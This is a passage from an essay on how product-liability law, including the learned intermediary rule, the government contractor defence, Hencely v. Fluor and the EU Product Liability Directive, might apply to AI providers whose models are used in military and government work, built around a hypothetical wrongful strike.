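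The warning also has to give the intermediary information they can use. Hogan Lovells' *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks* notes that makers of medical AI have difficulty deciding what to disclose about uncertain outputs and known ways of failing. Stating the intended use makes that decision easier. A warning that a model "misses up to 5 in 100 important Farsi documents" gives an analyst a clearer reason to look again than "may make mistakes," which applies to any system.

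### What official approval protects

Drug and device makers have argued that following the FDA's decisions should protect them from state claims. The Supreme Court accepted this argument for one kind of device and rejected it for a drug.

Charles Riegel's doctor inflated a Medtronic balloon catheter beyond the pressure on its label, in an artery where the label advised against using it. The balloon burst, and Riegel needed emergency bypass surgery. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court ruled for Medtronic 8 to 1. The device statute bars states from adding to federal safety requirements, and the catheter had gone through premarket approval, after which a maker cannot change the design without permission. A patient can still sue if the maker broke the FDA's own requirements. In 1996, the Court had refused similar protection to a device cleared through the 510(k) route, because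 that review only compares a device with an older one.

Diana Levine, a Vermont musician, lost part of an arm after a clinic injected the anti-nausea drug Phenergan by a risky method. The label warned of gangrene if the drug entered an artery but did not rule out the method. Wyeth, the maker, argued that the FDA had approved this wording. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 against the company because drug makers can strengthen a warning immediately and ask for the FDA's approval afterwards. Congress had also never barred state claims over prescription drugs, as it had for medical devices.

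AI providers have no federal approval to rely on as a defense. If Congress created an approval process, it would have to decide whether approval protects the provider from liability. Protection like Medtronic's would give companies a reason to submit their models for review but would leave some injured people with no claim. The rule for drugs seems better suited to AI, since a provider often learns of a failure after delivery and can warn its customers the same day.

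### The government contractor defence

Suppliers to the government have another defence. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the father of a Marine helicopter pilot who drowned after a crash sued the manufacturer. He argued that the escape hatch should have opened inward, but the government's contract required it to open outward. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled that state law must give way if the government approved precise specifications, the equipment conformed to them, and the supplier warned the government about the dangers involved. The Court restated these conditions in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026).

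The government contractor defence generally doesn't cover stock models, or defects that the government's specifications didn't address. The Court in *Boyle* gave the example of an air conditioner for which the government specifies only the cooling capacity. A state could still require the manufacturer to add a safety feature, because the manufacturer could comply with both the contract and state law.

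It is only partly true that a precise intended-use specification strengthens a provider's defence and an "any lawful use" contract weakens it, because *Boyle* is about how a product is built. An intended-use specification mostly states what the tool is for and how often it may fail, which is closer to specifying an air conditioner's cooling capacity than the design of a helicopter's escape hatch. If someone claimed that the sorting tool should have shown how confident it was in each answer, its 5% error limit would not have stopped the company from adding that feature.

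Some entries in the sample specification would help the company more. Only the agency may suspend the tool, so if an injured person claimed that the company should have switched it off, the company could answer that the government had forbidden it. The specification would also help the company prove that the tool conformed and that the government knew about the tool's weaknesses. But a tool that missed 8 in 100 important documents would breach the specification, and the company would lose the defence for any claim about missed documents.

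An "any lawful use" clause permits uses without specifying any features of the model, and a commercial model that an agency buys unchanged looks much like a stock model. The provider is in a stronger position if the government asks for a change. Suppose a contract set a maximum refusal rate, and someone died because the model had not refused a request. If the provider had warned of the danger, it could argue that the government had chosen this behaviour. Amodei's written warnings about Claude's unreliability would have been useful evidence for Anthropic if the company had given in to the Pentagon in February.

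Congress has already linked the government contractor defence to intended use for anti-terrorism technologies. Under the SAFETY Act of 2002, the Department of Homeland Security can certify a technology after reviewing whether it will perform as intended, matches the seller's specifications and is safe for its intended use. In lawsuits over a terrorist attack, courts then presume that the defence applies. A similar certificate for AI could reward companies for validating a use, but it could also make it harder for people the tool harms to recover damages.

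### Claims that arise from combat

Service members generally cannot sue the federal government for injuries connected with their service, under a rule the Supreme Court adopted in 1950 in *Feres v. United States*. They often sue contractors instead. A contractor that loses usually cannot recover the money from the government, because the Court held in 1977 that this would get around the rule.

Until this year, some federal courts also barred most claims against contractors working with combat forces. The Supreme Court rejected that approach 6 to 3 on 22 April 2026, in a case brought by Winston Hencely, an Army specialist who suffered permanent brain injuries when he confronted a suicide bomber at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan in 2016. The bomber worked under Fluor, a military contractor. The Army found that Fluor had failed to supervise him and had let him check out tools he did not need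 for his job, which he used to build the bomb.

Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for the majority that Hencely could sue because the military had neither ordered nor authorised what Fluor allegedly did wrong. The combat exception in the Federal Tort Claims Act, the statute that allows some negligence suits against the government, protects the military's own decisions but not a contractor that disobeys them. Morrison Foerster (2026) describes the result as a shift from a blanket rule to examining the particular conduct.

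Justice Samuel Alito warned in dissent that Fluor would defend itself by blaming the Army, which could force commanders to testify and let a jury judge their wartime decisions. The same thing would probably happen with AI, because a company sued over a targeting aid would say that an officer had chosen to rely on it.

A provider that did exactly what the military ordered still has a defence, but if a judge rejects it before trial, the provider cannot appeal until the case is over. This follows from the Supreme Court's unanimous ruling in February that compliance with government directives is a defence to liability rather than an immunity from suit, as Manfredi (2026) explains in *Supreme Court Holds That Denials Of Contractor "Immunity" Are Not Immediately Appealable*. Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026) predicts that defence contractors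 will reconsider their risks and prices. AI companies may ask the Pentagon to cover their losses, as a 1958 law allows it to do for unusually hazardous work.

### A strike based on the sorting tool

Suppose an analyst is working through a backlog during an air campaign. The tool puts an intercepted Farsi letter in the "read first" queue, with the stated reason that the writer is storing rockets at home, but the letter mentions only boxes. The analyst skips the full translation that the specification requires and nominates the writer as a target, a use the specification excludes. The strike kills four members of the writer's family, and their relatives want to sue in the United States.

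| Who sues whom | Main obstacles | What the specification changes |
|---|---|---|
| Relatives sue the US government | Immunity for wartime combat and for claims arising abroad | Nothing |
| Relatives sue the analyst | For negligence at work, federal law usually puts the government in the employee's place, and it is immune | Nothing in court, though it could support disciplinary action |
| Relatives sue the integrator | Proving a defect; secrecy; courts' reluctance to review military decisions | The exclusion and the skipped translation help the company |
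| Relatives sue the provider | The same, plus showing that the model was at fault rather than the system around it | The provider can say it supplied the model for a different use |
| A US soldier hurt in the strike sues the integrator | Proving a defect; secrecy | A tool that fell short of its specification would probably lose the *Boyle* defence |
| The agency sues the integrator | Showing a broken promise or a knowingly false claim | The agency has error limits to measure the tool against |

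The relatives' best claim is against the integrator, but it is difficult. The sample specification allows 1 in 100 of the tool's reasons to include something that is not in the document. If 200 documents a day reach the top queue, a tool that just meets the limit will invent something about twice a day. The integrator would say the tool met its specification. The relatives would reply that the integrator could foresee daily false reasons and analysts too rushed to check them. They could argue that a safer tool would have hidden its reason until the analyst had opened the passage it came from. Their case would be much stronger if the integrator's engineers had watched analysts skip the translation.

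If the contract allowed any lawful use and had no specification, the company could hardly call targeting a misuse. The relatives would then have a better argument about fault, but secrecy and military judgement would still be obstacles. In 2007 a federal appeals court dismissed a suit against Caterpillar, whose bulldozers the Israeli army had used to demolish homes. The US government had paid for the bulldozers, so ruling on the case would have required the court to question US foreign policy. Foreign victims do sometimes win. In 2024, after 16 years of litigation against the contractor CACI, a Virginia jury awarded $42 million to three Iraqis whom guards had abused at Abu Ghraib prison. CACI appealed. But those plaintiffs accused the contractor's own staff of taking part in the abuse, which is much more direct involvement than supplying software that misread a letter.

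The specification therefore moves blame from the company to the agency, which the relatives cannot sue, whereas a drug label moves it to a doctor, whom the patient can sue. This is a serious objection to letting declared uses protect companies from liability, even though the rule about translation might have prevented the strike. The Pentagon can offer condolence payments, but nobody can compel it to. Congress could require compensation in return for protecting companies, as it did in 1986, when it set up a fund for people injured by childhood vaccines and restricted their suits against the makers.

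### The new EU directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which replaces a 1985 directive, applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly covers software, including AI systems. An injured person does not have to prove that the maker was careless. Courts judge whether a product is defective partly by its reasonably foreseeable use, which under the preamble includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances. The company's stated purpose for the product is also relevant, but the company cannot use its terms to exclude liability to the injured person.

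Under these provisions, a company that supplies a defective component can be liable alongside the maker of the finished system, so the provider of a model used in government could be liable together with the integrator. But the component's maker is not liable if the defect came from the integrator's design or instructions, and a written specification would help to show which company was responsible. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the company refuses. It can also presume a defect when one is likely and the technology makes proof excessively difficult. An official's mistake does not reduce what the company owes the victim if a defect also caused the harm.

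Unlike the EU AI Act, the directive has no general exemption for military products, but it covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), and damage to property or personal data files. A person who lost an asylum claim because a summary left out the decisive fact could not sue under it for that loss alone. The European Commission proposed a companion law to make fault-based claims over AI easier, but abandoned it in 2025.

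### Liability in American bills

The AI LEAD Act, which senators introduced in September 2025, would apply product liability to AI developers nationwide, with claims for defective design, failure to warn and breach of an express warranty, according to National Law Review. As introduced, it would also treat customers as developers if they deliberately used a system contrary to its intended use. Courts would then look to the declared use to decide when responsibility passes to the customer. But a federal agency would keep its immunity unless Congress clearly removed it, so the relatives in the example would gain little.

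Since January 2026, California law has barred a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from defending itself by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The company can still argue that the customer's misuse was unforeseeable.

The RISE Act, a 2025 bill by Senator Cynthia Lummis, comes closest to making legal protection depend on something like a drug label. It would protect developers from civil suits when professionals such as doctors and lawyers make mistakes while using the developers' AI. In return, developers would have to publish a model card and the model's design specification, and tell those professionals about known limits, failure modes and appropriate areas of use. They would lose protection for reckless or wilful misconduct. Neither this bill nor the AI LEAD Act has become law.

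Lummis's bill would turn the learned intermediary rule into a statute but require only disclosure. A company could publish a poor error rate, or declare a broad area of use with little evidence, and still be protected from liability. A drug maker, by contrast, has to prove its product works before it can rely on a warning to the doctor. A better version of the bill would protect a company only for uses on which it had published test results. For government work, it would also have to name someone the victim of a bad decision could sue.
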